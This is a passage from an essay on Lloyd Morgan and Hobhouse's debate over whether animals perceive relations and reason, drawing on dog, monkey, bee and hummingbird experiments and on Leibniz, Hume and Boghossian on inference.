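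Later, Morgan gave Tony a stick with a crook at one end, which hooked on the rail when he pulled. He could have freed it by pushing it up a little. Instead he tugged at it for half an hour or more, holding it by the end, by the middle and near the crook, until he seized the crook itself and broke it off. A man who had stopped for a couple of minutes said that the dog was clever and knew where the hitch was.

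Morgan had earlier seen two Scotch terrier puppies in a similar difficulty, and one of them would have impressed this man even more. When sent back for its cane, it immediately took one end and dragged the cane through. On its next attempt, it took the middle again and got stuck. A Yorkshire terrier named Toddy, who was good at finding hidden balls, was no better after an hour than at the start.

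These useful observations show only that these dogs did not see how to solve this problem, not that dogs perceive no relations at all. Morgan had no doubt that a dog could learn to bring a stick through railings. If one had, under his canon he would have had to attribute its success to trial and error, provided that this fairly explained what he saw. For him to conclude that a dog perceived the relation, it would have had to do something that gradual learning could not explain.

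### Showing and telling

Morgan regarded the ability to describe things as conclusive evidence that an animal perceives relations. You can show somebody where to hold the knob-kerrie, or point to the place, without thinking about distances. But to describe the place, you have to say something like "a few inches from the knob", which states a relation. Morgan challenged the reader to describe the place any other way.

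Morgan found a simple test of this in children. If you ask a boy of five or six how he does some familiar task, he will probably want to show you. If you insist that he tell you, Morgan says, he will be puzzled, partly because he is short of words and partly because he has to look back at what he did and pick out how one part was related to another, which he has never needed to do before.

Morgan thought that if the ability to perceive relations evolved, it probably did so because it helped people describe things to one another. He could not see how it would help a fox terrier, since Tony carried the stick perfectly well without it. Primitive people may have lived much like the animals around them, but they lived in communities and could have gained a great deal from such descriptions.

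Animals communicate too, but in Morgan's view they only indicate. He quotes the geologist H. B. Medlicott, who heard a large herd of wild pigs give one kind of cry and run for the open. A few minutes later a different uproar broke out, some of the pigs rushed towards it, and a leopard jumped out of the scuffle. Medlicott supposed that the earlier attacker had been a tiger and that each cry gave the pigs a picture of the animal to expect. Morgan thinks this possible, although the cries may have conveyed only terror or a readiness to fight. A pig would not have learned from either cry that the tiger was between it and the river.

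Morgan treats a more remarkable story in the same way. A Bristol merchant left a small dog at an inn in Devon, where the landlord's dog beat it in a fight. The small dog disappeared and came back with a larger dog, which attacked the landlord's dog. From the description, the merchant recognised the larger dog as his own dog, Boxer. Morgan points out that Boxer only had to follow the small dog, so the story doesn't show that the small dog told him what had happened. A better test, he suggests, would be to take the small dog away after it had fetched the larger one, and see whether the larger one still went and attacked the dog that had beaten its companion.

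Medlicott believed that language created human knowledge by giving the brain signs for relations, which the senses cannot detect. Morgan agreed that signs mattered but thought they could not be the whole explanation, because there must already be something in experience for a sign to pick out. He held that the transition is in experience from the beginning, and that a word like "near" or "between" helps people attend to it.

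Morgan saw that the test works in only one direction. An animal might perceive relations without having signs for them, which he thought "not impossible", though difficult to establish. He did not consider the opposite problem, that someone might learn to use "near" and "between" correctly in much the way Tony learned to hold the stick. Ignoring that problem was reasonable enough when the only speakers were human, but it is less safe now that machines can produce fluent descriptions.

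### Hobhouse's looser sense

When Hobhouse said that animals perceive relations, he meant only that relations help determine the character of what they see. A dog sees a different scene when a bone is on the far side of a fence than when it is on the near side. In Hobhouse's sense, the dog therefore perceives where the bone is in relation to the fence. It probably doesn't in Morgan's sense, because it can see either scene without thinking about the relation apart from the bone and the fence.

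They could have settled that difference by agreeing on a word, but Hobhouse also wanted to mark an advance within animal intelligence. He believed that apes had more "articulate" ideas than dogs did, meaning that they could hold fairly distinct things in mind in a fairly distinct relation. He wrote that the relation is explicit at this stage, and that animals do not arrive at their ideas by any kind of analysis. Morgan says he has some difficulty in following this. In his own theory, to make a relation explicit is to begin analysing, so an explicit relation that nobody has analysed makes no sense.

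Hobhouse was probably not contradicting himself. He says that this case involves related objects and not "the relation as such". An ape might have both a stick and a banana clearly in mind, and see that this stick will reach that banana, without thinking about length or reach in general. It would be explicitly aware of a fact about those two things. Morgan's contrast between focal and marginal has no obvious place for this, because the relation is neither a dim feeling nor a separate object of thought. Morgan was not wholly satisfied with Hobhouse's treatment, though he acknowledged that Hobhouse had distinguished the higher and lower phases of animal intelligence in a way Morgan himself had not attempted.

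Hobhouse and Morgan agreed more closely about attention. In 1913, Hobhouse observed that when he wrote, the meanings and grammatical connections of words guided his choice without his thinking about them. If he wondered whether a word was suitable, he could make these connections explicit by attending to them. This closely resembles Morgan's account of a relation becoming focal. But Hobhouse compared consciousness to the light round a lamp, which fades into the dark with no clear edge. The comparison suggests that there are intermediate cases, but leaves open whether analysis itself comes in degrees.

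### The vine and the drone-fly

A. J. Kinnaman, who studied two captive rhesus monkeys, thought they might reason by analogy. He imagines a man who handled a vine yesterday without harm. Today the man sees another vine much like it, handles that too, and is poisoned. The man did not list the ways the vines were alike, and he might be unable to name even one. He was only dimly aware of a resemblance. Kinnaman says that up to this point the man and the monkey have done the same thing.

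Morgan replies with the example of a chick that has experienced bees and then avoids a drone-fly, a harmless insect that looks like a bee. The chick acts on a resemblance just as the man does, so if the man reasoned by analogy, the chick did too. This was awkward for Kinnaman, who had been willing to concede that chicks cannot reason by analogy and doubted only whether the same was true of his monkeys.

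Morgan wanted to keep the phrase for cases where someone perceives that two relations are similar. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* (2022) gives the example of preschoolers who, when asked "duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?", often say "duckling", which matches an object in the question. A cub is not much like a duckling, so to get the right answer they have to notice that each is the young of the other animal in its pair. The chick has no such relation to compare when it sees a fly that looks like a bee and leaves it alone.

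### Choosing the larger

Morgan's distinction concerns what an animal attends to, which nobody can observe, but later psychologists found something related that they could measure. Wolfgang Köhler, who had adopted Hobhouse's problem tasks for his apes, trained hens to find grain on one of two grey papers, for instance the darker one. He then replaced the lighter paper with one darker than both. A hen that had learned to go to a particular grey should have stayed with it, but the hens tended to choose the new paper. Köhler concluded that they had learned to choose the darker of two. Psychologists call this *transposition*, by analogy with a tune, which stays the same when a musician moves it to another key.

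*The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (2020) explains why such tasks seem to require more than a single association. If an animal has to choose the lighter of two cards, grey is right when the other card is black and wrong when it is white, so the animal has to compare the cards every time. An animal learning an absolute value can learn to choose grey.

In 1937 the American psychologist Kenneth Spence showed that an animal could pass Köhler's test without comparing anything. He assumed that reward makes an animal more inclined to approach the rewarded stimulus and, to a lesser extent, anything similar. He also assumed that failure makes it less inclined to approach the unrewarded stimulus and anything like it. Given a choice, the animal goes to whichever stimulus it is more inclined to approach overall.

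Suppose an experimenter rewards an animal for choosing a square of size 4 and never for choosing one of size 3. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Spence's data. Let the effect of reward be 10 at size 4 and the effect of failure be 6 at size 3, and let both fall away on either side in a bell-shaped curve. The net strength at size *x* is then

10·exp(−(*x* − 4)²/8) − 6·exp(−(*x* − 3)²/8)

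At size 5, for example, reward contributes about 8.8 and failure takes away about 3.6, which leaves 5.2.

| Size | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net strength | 2.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The animal prefers size 4 to size 3, as it was trained to. Offered 4 and 5, it chooses 5, though it has never been rewarded for choosing that size. It prefers 5 because 5 is further than 4 from the unrewarded size and so loses less strength, not because it has learned to choose the larger, as Köhler would have inferred. Psychologists call this *peak shift*, because the greatest strength has moved from the rewarded size to a little below 5.

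The two explanations predict different choices at larger sizes. An animal that has learned to choose the larger size should choose 6 over 5, but this one chooses 5 over 6 and 7 over 8. So a test with sizes close to those used in training cannot show that an animal is comparing them. The experimenter has to include pairs for which Spence's account predicts that the animal will choose the smaller size.

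*Size is relative* (2022) describes an attempt to do this with wild hummingbirds. The birds took 12 trials on average to learn which of two flowers held a reward, even though the flowers differed only in size and the researchers moved them between visits. In later tests, the birds chose the flower of the right relative size 70 per cent of the time, and the pattern of their choices did not fit peak shift. This is good evidence against Spence's explanation for these birds. But many of their choices went the other way, and an animal can learn about absolute and relative size at the same time.

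Some fish have passed what looks like a harder test. *Zebrafish excel in number discrimination under an operant conditioning paradigm* (2022) reports that zebrafish trained to choose between numbers of items then chose correctly between areas, without being rewarded during the test. In Spence's account, strength belongs to particular values and to others like them, so a preference for one number of dots would not explain the choice between areas unless the fish treat number and area as amounts on a single scale. They may well do that, but they would still need to respond to which amount is larger.

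The same paper cites experiments in which pigeons applied a rule learned from one pair of numbers to others, and one in which honeybees learned the particular number instead. But according to *Application of an abstract concept across magnitude dimensions by fish* (2020), honeybees have also transferred what they learned about number to size, which suggests that they can learn relations too. We should therefore be careful about calling a species relational or non-relational, because the same kind of animal may use different strategies in different tasks.

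None of this would have forced Morgan to change his mind. He already accepted that a dog responds to the difference between near and far, and a hummingbird whose attention passes from a small flower to a large one could have a similar marginal awareness of the change. Transposition experiments can show that an animal chooses by a relation rather than by absolute size, but not that it has thought about the relation separately from the objects.

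### Matching one pair to another

Relational matching seems to get closer to what Morgan had in mind. The animal sees a sample, such as two identical triangles, and then has to choose between two identical circles and a square with a star. The circles are right because, like the triangles, they are the same as each other. If the sample is a triangle and a cross, the square and the star are right. The correct choice need not share any shape with the sample, so the animal cannot succeed by finding a matching object, as the preschoolers did when they answered "duckling". It apparently has to compare one relation with another, as Morgan's reader did with the rows of dots.

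Relational matching is hard for most animals. In *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011) trained five tufted capuchins with several small sets of stimuli and with a large one, varying how many items made up each stimulus, to see whether the monkeys could then match new stimuli. They reported the first evidence of relational matching in a New World monkey, one of the species native to Central and South America. Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson had similar success with some of their baboons, but only after thousands of trials. Anna Smirnova and her colleagues found that hooded crows that had learned to match single stimuli by features such as colour and shape could then match pairs without any training on pairs.

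Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported in 1997 that chimpanzees without language training could match pairs if they had previously learned to use one token for identical items and another for different ones. This fits Morgan's idea that signs and the perception of relations are connected. The tokens may have made it easier for the chimpanzees to attend to sameness, much as Medlicott thought words had done for humans.

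A simpler explanation is that the chimpanzee matches tokens in its mind. If a pair of triangles and a pair of circles both call up the "same" token, the chimpanzee can match one token to the other as it would match two objects, which is easier than matching relations. Whether this counts as perceiving the relation depends on what the chimpanzee had to notice to learn the tokens. It must at least have responded to something that all identical pairs have in common, whatever their shape.

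Symbols also have a practical advantage, according to *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* (2021). Without them, an experimenter might reward an animal over many trials for choosing the larger object and then, over many more, for choosing the smaller. An animal that uses symbols can learn labels for "larger" and "smaller" at the same time. The experimenter can then find out whether it knows both sides of the relation, instead of only the one it was last rewarded for.

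### Sameness or uniformity

An animal might match pairs without recognising sameness, by noticing how varied each pair looks. Two triangles make a uniform pattern, as do two circles, while a square and a star make a more varied one. The animal could match one uniform pattern to another, as it might match one dark pattern to another.

Researchers often measure variety by *entropy*, the sum of −*p*·log₂*p* over all the kinds of item in a set, where *p* is the proportion of items that belong to each kind. Two identical items have an entropy of 0. Two different items have an entropy of 1, because each kind has a proportion of ½. Sixteen identical items also have an entropy of 0, but sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find large sets easier than pairs. The number of items should matter much less to someone who judges only whether all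 the items are the same.

*Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* treats this and the amount of training required as general weaknesses of matching tasks. It recommends spatial mapping tasks, which researchers have already used with vertebrates. In such a task, an animal might see food hidden under the middle cup of three and then have to search a different set of three. The two sets are equally varied, so the animal cannot use variety to find the food and has to use the position of one cup relative to the others.

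In 2008 Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli used the explanation by variety in a broader argument. They accepted that animals respond to many relations that they can perceive, such as larger, darker and more varied. But they thought that only humans reinterpret these relations in terms of the roles that things play, whatever the things look like. In the question about the duck and the tiger, the duck has the role of parent. The pattern of a picture doesn't have to show this role, and a person can apply it equally well to an oak and an acorn. They called their argument "Darwin's mistake" because they believed Darwin was wrong to think that the human mind differs from animal minds only in degree.

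Some researchers have replied that relational learning is widespread. *A reconstruction theory of relational schema induction* (2021) says that the crucial test is how an animal does on its first trial with new stimuli, before it can learn about them. Bees do significantly better than chance on new pairs, and the paper takes this to suggest that abstract relations are not unique to humans. *Application of an abstract concept across magnitude dimensions by fish* cites honeybees that learned about sameness and difference with smells and transferred this to things they saw, which they could not have done if they had only learned which smell to choose.

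These impressive results are hard to reconcile with the view that animals learn only about particular stimuli, but Penn and his colleagues did not hold that view. They could accept that a bee detects whether two impressions match, whichever sense they come through, and still deny that it understands one thing as standing in a role to another. The crow results are a better argument against the claim that relational matching requires language or tokens. They don't settle the argument about roles, because two identical circles have the same role and can be swapped without changing anything. Swapping the parent and its young in the question about the duck and the tiger does change the answer.

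## What analysis adds, and whether it comes in degrees

Someone can notice a relation without reasoning about anything. She may see that two billiard balls are a span (the width of a spread hand) apart and think no more about it. In his chapter on conceptual thought, Morgan describes the further step she has to take. He replaces the balls with two pieces of chalk, then with other small objects, always a span apart. When she realises that the distance stays the same as the objects change, she can think about the distance on its own, as something that could apply to any two things.

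Morgan calls this analysis because it detaches the relation from the things it relates. It also involves synthesis, since she has to combine what she found in many cases into one general idea. He insists that she does this consciously. If she only saw pair after pair, the distance might begin to feel familiar, but she would not yet have an idea of it. He also thinks, less confidently, that she would not get far without a word for it. If we try to picture similarity in general, we end up picturing two similar things. The word "similarity" lets us think about the general idea without choosing an example.

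We separate qualities from objects in much the same way. A person who compares a rose, a violet and a carnation can notice that they smell different, but she has to analyse many such experiences before she can think about scent apart from flowers. Morgan remarks that we are then so pleased with the result that we say the rose *has* scent, as if it owned the scent.

### Looking for a ball

General ideas are useful in practice because we can combine them into plans. Morgan illustrates this with experiments on children that a Dr Lindley had reported. Someone dropped a ball in a grass field, and each child set out from a stake in the middle to look for it. The children wandered about, sometimes searching the same corner repeatedly, until they happened to come within five or six feet of the ball and saw it, which could take a long time. Most adults walked in a widening spiral, or up and down the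 field in parallel lines ten or twelve feet apart, and needed only four or five minutes.

The adults' spacing follows from how close they had to be to see the ball. If the ball comes into view at five feet, a person walking in a straight line sees everything in a strip ten feet wide, so lines ten feet apart leave no gaps. Ten lines would cover a field a hundred feet square. Walking them all would mean covering about a thousand feet, which takes roughly four minutes at an ordinary pace, wherever the ball is.

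The children probably had all the experience they needed to work this out, since they must often have failed to see something until they were close to it. But the adults had separated the distance at which a ball becomes visible from the particular times they had found one, and had combined it with what they knew about the shape of the field. Morgan calls the result an *ideal construction*, meaning a construction out of ideas. Stout used the phrase too, for our whole conception of the external world.

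People can revise a construction of this kind when it doesn't fit. If the grass is longer in one corner, the ball may be visible there from only three feet away, so the searcher can bring her lines closer together. Occasionally people have to start again with a different plan, as Morgan says astronomers did when they gave up Ptolemy's system.

An adult can also say why her plan is bound to work, whereas a child can say only that looking around usually works. Morgan threw balls and marked stones for dogs hundreds of times and never saw a dog search systematically. However, a systematic search does not prove that the searcher worked anything out, since a person might walk in a spiral because she has seen somebody else do it.

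### A latch that sticks

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, had given a similar account of reasoning in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He said that a reasoner picks out one feature of a situation that matters for her purpose, and works out what to do from that feature instead of from the situation as a whole. He admitted that he had not reasoned this way about his own lamp. He discovered by accident that the flame stopped flickering if he slightly raised the collar that held the glass chimney, so he kept the collar up with a small wedge. He thought that someone who understood how air behaves could have seen what was wrong and inferred the remedy immediately.

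James's lamp worked as well with the wedge as it would have if he had understood it. The advantage of understanding is easier to see when something goes wrong, as with the door latch described earlier. Someone who has analysed the latch knows that a bar on the door sits behind the lip of a catch on the doorpost, and that the door will not open until the bar is above the lip. She has picked out one relation, the height of the bar relative to the lip, and can ignore nearly everything else about the door.

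Suppose the thumb-piece goes down half an inch, and the arm of the lever that raises the bar is one and a half times as long as the arm she presses. The bar then rises by

½ × 1½ = ¾ inch

If it has to rise five eighths of an inch to get over the lip, it clears it by an eighth.

Now the hinges loosen, and the latch side of the door drops a quarter of an inch. The bar drops with it, but the catch stays where it is. The bar now has to rise seven eighths of an inch and can still rise only three quarters, so the door stays shut. People who have only the habit will press again, probably harder, which can't help because the thumb-piece already goes down as far as it can. The analyst can find the fault by watching the bar and the lip as she presses, and then lift the door by its handle while pressing the thumb-piece. Lifting was never part of the habit, but she can work it out without having seen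 anyone do it.

She could also have predicted that the latch would fail once the door had dropped by more than an eighth of an inch, and she can explain all this to a child. When she meets a fastening she has never seen before, she knows to ask what is holding the door and which way that part has to move to get clear. The same questions work for a bolt, which has to slide sideways, and a hook, which has to come up.

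Habit can match any one of these successes. A person who rattles the door for long enough will probably lift it, and may then lift it every time, as James kept his wedge. The analyst's advantage is that she need not have met the problem before. She can still be wrong, and may waste an afternoon on the hinges when the door sticks because damp has swollen the wood. She would still be reasoning in Morgan's sense, which depends on how she reached her conclusion and not on whether it was true.

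### Seeing the "therefore"

Morgan reserves the word *reason* for cases in which someone uses general ideas to deal with a situation and knows that her conclusion follows from them. The analyst thinks that the bar has dropped and that *therefore* she must lift the door. Only a being "able to focus the therefore" is rational in this sense, so she has to attend to the connection between the two thoughts, as Morgan's reader attended to the gap between two dots.

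A householder may lift an awkward door every day without any "therefore" crossing her mind. According to Morgan, she reasoned about it when the problem was new, and she can still explain why she lifts the door. Her lodger may lift it in exactly the same way because he has watched her. Morgan would call the lodger's action *pseudo-rational*. He says that a person cannot immediately explain an action of this kind, because he never reasoned about it. An explanation is therefore evidence that someone has reasoned at some time, even if she did not do so today.

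The evidence is weaker than Morgan suggests, because the lodger could copy the explanation as well as the action. He could say "It's because the door has dropped" only because he heard her say it. To find out whether he understands this, we would have to ask him a question he has not heard answered, such as whether moving the catch up would help. It would make things worse, and he can work this out only if he knows what the catch has to do with the problem.

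Reasoning can also be as quick as habit. Morgan describes how the idea of natural selection came suddenly to both Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace as they read Malthus on population. The conclusion came first and the logic afterwards, so we cannot distinguish reasoning from learned expectation by speed. Morgan was willing to call these flashes implicit reasoning because both men could also reason explicitly. He would not say the same about whatever went on in the mind of Newton's dog, Diamond, without independent evidence that Diamond was rational. He attached the same condition to his canon, and it means that we have to judge a flash of insight partly by what else the thinker can do.

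### From the chicken to the metaphysician

Hobhouse thought it arbitrary to restrict the word "reason" in this way. His argument, which Morgan quotes from *Mind in Evolution*, starts with a chicken that avoids a caterpillar because it dislikes the taste. We may say the chicken doesn't reason, because it doesn't know what makes the caterpillar taste bad. A chemist does know, because he has found that the caterpillar secretes a certain acid. But Hobhouse asks whether the chemist can explain why that acid tastes acrid, or how an unpleasant experience should affect what the chicken does next.

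Hobhouse then considers a horse that has learned to lift a latch. We do not think the horse reasons, since it has merely found out how to do it. We say a man reasons when he shows a child that pressing the latch at one point lifts it out of a catch at another, because he has analysed the process. But a physicist might object that the man knows nothing about it unless he sees that it involves the principle of the lever. A metaphysician might then object that the physicist does not understand this principle unless he can decide whether it is true of reality, and how we could know.

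At each stage of analysis, a person can make much the same complaint about someone at the stage before as we made about the horse. Hobhouse concluded that no new faculty appears anywhere in the series, and that the old ones develop further. If we say that all human beings reason and no animals do, we are equating reason "arbitrarily with a certain grade in the development of analysis".

Morgan had imagined a rather similar series of questions for a different purpose. In Brazil he once saw a black and red coral snake and told his companion that it had recently cast its skin, which he knew because its colours were so bright. He then imagines the companion questioning him further. The companion asks whether he has seen many coral snakes that had just shed their skins. Morgan says he has not, but he has seen other kinds, and snakes are all alike in this respect. When the companion asks how he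 can know that, since nobody has examined every snake, Morgan answers that nature is uniform. If he found a snake tomorrow with a new skin and dull colours, he would say that it was ill. The companion observes that nothing is likely to shake the assumption that nature is uniform, and Morgan agrees, because without it he could not explain anything.

So Morgan also knew that one can nearly always ask for a deeper explanation. But he had already given a reason in his first answer for what he said about the snake. Eventually running out of reasons, as anyone would, does not show that he had merely got into the habit of saying "new skin" when he saw bright colours.

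### The bolt and the staple

Morgan could accept that some people analyse more deeply than others, but he saw no grounds for thinking that the chicken or the horse had analysed anything. He replied, "It is not a question of a certain grade but of any grade", and cited Hobhouse himself in support.

Hobhouse's remark that animals do not get their ideas by analysis comes from a passage headed "Absence of Analysis". He wrote there that his own animals learned that doing a certain thing produced the result they wanted, but showed no understanding of how or why. One of his fastenings was a bolt that the animal had to push back. A dog named Jack and the elephant both knew they had to push it, but Hobhouse says they never grasped that this was to clear the staple, the metal loop that holds a bolt in place. He thought this was why they found the bolt so difficult.

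His explanation is plausible. If you know only that you have to push a bolt, you do not know how far to push it. A bolt that is halfway out of its staple still holds the door, so you may push slightly less vigorously than last time and fail to open the door. Once you know that the bolt has to clear the staple, you can see how much further it has to go.

Hobhouse's testimony supports Morgan on the dog and the elephant. It also makes it hard to claim much for the horse, since nothing in Hobhouse's description suggests that it knew more about its latch than Jack knew about the bolt. Hobhouse wrote that none of his animals understood what they were doing, "with the possible exception now and again of the monkeys". Morgan quotes these words in his reply but does not comment on them. If analysis develops by degrees, we should expect to find animals that occasionally see why their actions work.

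Morgan's chapter also includes some contrary evidence from Thorndike, who had tested monkeys with mechanisms such as bars, hooks and loops. The monkeys learned much faster than his cats had, but he thought they were still only keeping whichever of their natural movements happened to succeed, and he found no evidence that they had reasoned about the mechanisms. This does not rule out an occasional insight among Hobhouse's monkeys, though Hobhouse's own cautious phrase is not strong evidence for one.

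### Whether there is a first step

Hobhouse's series shows that people can understand a latch more or less deeply. This does not mean that the horse understands it slightly, just as the fact that cars travel at different speeds does not mean that a parked car is moving slowly.

The physicist also goes too far when he says the man knows nothing about the latch. The man knows it has to come out of a catch, which is enough to tell him what is wrong when the door drops. James held that the essential feature of a thing depends on what we want to do with it. To get the door open, we need to know about the bar and the lip. To design a latch that a small child can work, we need to know about the lever too. The metaphysician's question would not help with either job. A sensible way to decide whether an analysis goes deep enough is therefore to ask what it is for.

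This also suggests that the steps in the series differ in which relations a person has picked out. The man has picked out the one between the latch and the catch, and the physicist adds the one between the two arms of the lever. If Morgan is right about the horse, it has picked out none, and the difference between none and one is not arbitrary. Morgan draws his own line there, holding that anyone who reaches a concept by analysis, "of however low a grade", and uses it to understand a particular case has gone beyond mere sense-experience.

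Hobhouse might still have asked whether picking out a single relation is all or nothing. Morgan's own account suggests that it comes in degrees. He says abstraction depends largely on how strongly we attend to one thing and how far everything else fades. An early form of it occurs in sense-experience, when something holds our attention so firmly that the surroundings almost disappear. Later, when a person first begins to notice qualities, the colour of a rose stands out from its form, but she does not yet think of colour apart from the rose. Morgan calls this separation "only incipient". If analysis grows out of attention in this way, it is hard to see how Morgan could rule out a faint beginning of it in a horse.

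Morgan also describes adults who judge things by a standard they have not analysed. He notes that plenty of people consider themselves good judges of claret but could not say what makes a good one good. He quotes the poet and critic Matthew Arnold, who thought that we recognise great poetry better by reading examples than by defining its qualities. Other critics do analyse the standard, and can say where and by how much a work falls short of it. Morgan counts both kinds of assessment as judgments because both involve a comparison. So by his account there are stages between simply enjoying a wine and being able to explain why it is good.

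He did not think animals reach even the first of these stages. A hen bird can choose between two displaying males without comparing them, because she need only feel more strongly drawn to one. The existence of intermediate stages in people does not show that any animal has reached one.

The difference between habit and analysis would still be real if analysis began gradually. If you press a latch's thumb-piece slowly, the bar rises by degrees, but the door stays shut until the bar clears the lip. A child may come to understand the latch just as gradually, and for a while nobody may be able to tell whether she understands it. But by the end she can deal with a door that has dropped, which she couldn't do at the beginning.

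Morgan's own metaphor is compatible with this. He calls the perception of relations the turning-point in the curve of mental development, and a curve can turn without a break. According to Tolman, Morgan later became well known for a theory he called emergentism, which held that the mind had evolved but that its higher forms could not be reduced to lower ones.

### Two processes in one person

People constantly use both habit and reasoning, which makes it easy to think that one shades into the other. Stout treated perceptual and ideational process as different in kind, but he thought they could work together in a single action. In his example, a man running for his life over rocks judges every jump by eye, and he may also be heading for a particular boat because he has worked out that it is his only chance of escape. Morgan says in his last chapter that a man "is not rational in place of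 being intelligent; he is both", and that human beings kept the older way of living when they began to reason.

The two processes also influence each other. Morgan thought that educated people probably never perceive things quite as they would if they could not reason, because the ideas they have formed affect what they perceive. An experienced joiner may see at a glance that a door has dropped, though as an apprentice he had to work this out. He then judges by feel how hard to pull the door up by the handle. It would be hard to say exactly where his reasoning stops.

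But a mixture is different from an intermediate stage. You can walk to the station and then take a train without ever travelling in a way halfway between the two. The joiner's mixed performance is therefore poor evidence for Hobhouse's view that the whole question is one of degree. It also suggests that people's actions can't always be sorted into two kinds, because a person may need both processes to open one door.

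### How much of the quarrel was about words

Morgan says twice in his chapter on whether animals reason that Hobhouse's interpretation agrees with his own in essentials. He was largely right. Both believed that Jack knew what to do with the bolt but not why. Hobhouse also held that we pass from perception to conception when we think about a relation in itself, apart from the things it connects in a particular case. This is very close to what Morgan says about the billiard balls.

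Morgan thought that writers who agreed about so much used the word "reason" differently because they wanted to emphasise different things. Some applied it to everything from a dog's expectations to a scientist's deductions to stress the continuity of evolution, while others kept it for the higher stages to stress the differences. When supporters of evolution were still trying to get the theory accepted, they naturally emphasised what people and animals had in common. Now that it was accepted, Morgan thought it would be more useful to distinguish the stages.

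This explanation fits Romanes better than Hobhouse, who wanted to preserve the differences at least as much as Morgan did. Tolman quotes Hobhouse's complaint that evolutionary psychology was tempted "to level distinctions of kind". Hobhouse was thinking of the followers of Herbert Spencer, a philosopher who believed that human society developed automatically by the same laws as the rest of nature. On their view, he wrote, a pigeon fancier ought to have more to teach us about human progress than a historian like Gibbon.

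So when Hobhouse calls reasoning a matter of degree, he can hardly mean that human thought is just more of what goes on in a dog. His stages of development, which end in a difference of kind, are much the same idea as Morgan's turning-point. They still disagree about the word "reason", but mostly about where in this development to start using it.

Suppose that one of the monkeys, on a good day, really did see that the bolt had to clear the staple. Hobhouse could say that the power of analysis was beginning to develop in monkeys without deciding whether to call it reason. Morgan would have to concede more, because he had put his boundary at the very lowest grade of concept, and this monkey would have crossed it, if only for a moment. In his last chapter, Morgan admitted that a few stories about animals do seem to require rational thought. He expected the need for it to disappear if all the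 circumstances were known, but said he would not hesitate to change his mind if careful experiments showed otherwise.

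## Whether acting on expectation is a kind of inference

Morgan kept the word "reason" for action guided by a scheme that analysis has made possible, but he was willing to call a dog's expectations "intelligent inferences". Whether they really are inferences depends on what inferring requires. Philosophers have given very different answers, and many have tested theirs on the same dog.

In an ancient story that later writers credit to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a dog follows its prey to a place where three paths meet. It sniffs at the first two paths, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. A person who did this could explain that the animal must have gone one of three ways and had not gone the first or the second, so it had gone the third. Logicians call this pattern *disjunctive syllogism*, and its simplest form is "P or Q; not P; therefore Q". Aberdein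 recounts how John Preston defended the dog's logic in a debate at Cambridge in 1615, using a hound that had only two ways to choose from. Preston argued that the hound held one premise in its mind, discovered the other by smell, and acted on the conclusion.

Everyone in the dispute agrees that the dog acts on an expectation about a path it has not smelled. They disagree about what else must be true of the dog before we can say it inferred where the prey was.

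### Leibniz and Hume

Leibniz wrote in his *Monadology* of 1714 that memory gives animals something that resembles reason but isn't reason. If you show a dog the stick it was beaten with, it remembers the pain and runs away. He thought people act this way in three quarters of what they do. Most of us expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, whereas an astronomer expects it because he knows why it rises. Elsewhere he remarked that animals are easy to trap because they rely on past experience and cannot tell when the causes have changed.

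Hume, writing a generation later, gave an example similar to the dog that ran straight to the drain. An old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to younger dogs and waits where the hare is likely to double back. Hume agreed with Leibniz that only experience had taught it this. But he thought that people's expectations about the world have no better basis. We expect bread to nourish us because it always has. If we try to justify this by saying that the future will resemble the past, our only evidence is that it has done so up to now. We form the expectation out of custom, as the greyhound does when it expects the hare to double back. Hume therefore said that animals make inferences just as we do, and that reasoning guides neither their inferences nor ours.

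Hume also drew a rule from this: if people and animals do something equally well, an explanation too subtle for a dog or a small child is probably wrong for adults too. By this rule, we should not suppose that a philosopher who steps back from a fire has done more than a dog that does the same. Morgan's canon, by contrast, is a caution against attributing a philosopher's reasoning to the dog.

Leibniz and Hume hardly differ about dogs, or about most people most of the time, but they do differ about the astronomer. An astronomer can predict an eclipse on a date when nothing of the kind has ever happened before, which someone who expects the sun to rise only because he has seen many mornings cannot do. Hume could rightly say that the laws of astronomy also rest on past cases, but Leibniz's distinction between these two people survives even if all prediction ultimately rests on custom. If Chrysippus's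 dog has often found its prey on the last remaining path, both philosophers would say that experience explains what it did, though Hume would call this an inference and Leibniz would call it an imitation of one.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

A modern argument against Hume's broad use of the word "inference" starts from the fact that one thought can cause another without any inference. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga. You are so startled to see your friend Aline that you spill your coffee, and then you notice a stain on your shirt. Your belief that you see Aline helped cause your belief about the stain, but you did not infer one from the other.

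One thought can directly cause another without the thinker inferring the second from the first, so the indirect route from Aline to the shirt is not the whole problem. In Boghossian's example, whenever a certain depressive thinks that he is having fun, he immediately thinks that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he does not infer the suffering from the fun, because he does not think that his having fun is any reason to believe in the suffering. Boghossian concludes that a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. He calls this the *taking condition*.

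Boghossian's condition sounds like Morgan's requirement that a rational being can "focus the therefore", but Boghossian wants his to cover much more ordinary thinking. His standard case is someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, concludes that the streets are wet, and chooses her shoes accordingly.

The condition also explains several things about reasoning. A scientist will probably not mind being told that her conclusion could be false even though her evidence is correct, but a mathematician would mind very much, because the two take their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, yet it seems impossible for an ordinary person to infer it directly from them. According to Boghossian, this is because she cannot see that the axioms support the theorem until she has been through the proof.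 We also criticise people for reasoning badly but not for digesting badly, which makes sense if reasoning, unlike digestion, is something they do.

Chrysippus's dog satisfies the condition only if it takes the lack of scent on two paths to support the conclusion that the prey went down the third. Running down the third path does not show this, because the dog could be like the depressive. It could simply be disposed always to run down the remaining path after finding no scent on the other two.

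### What the Tortoise would not grant

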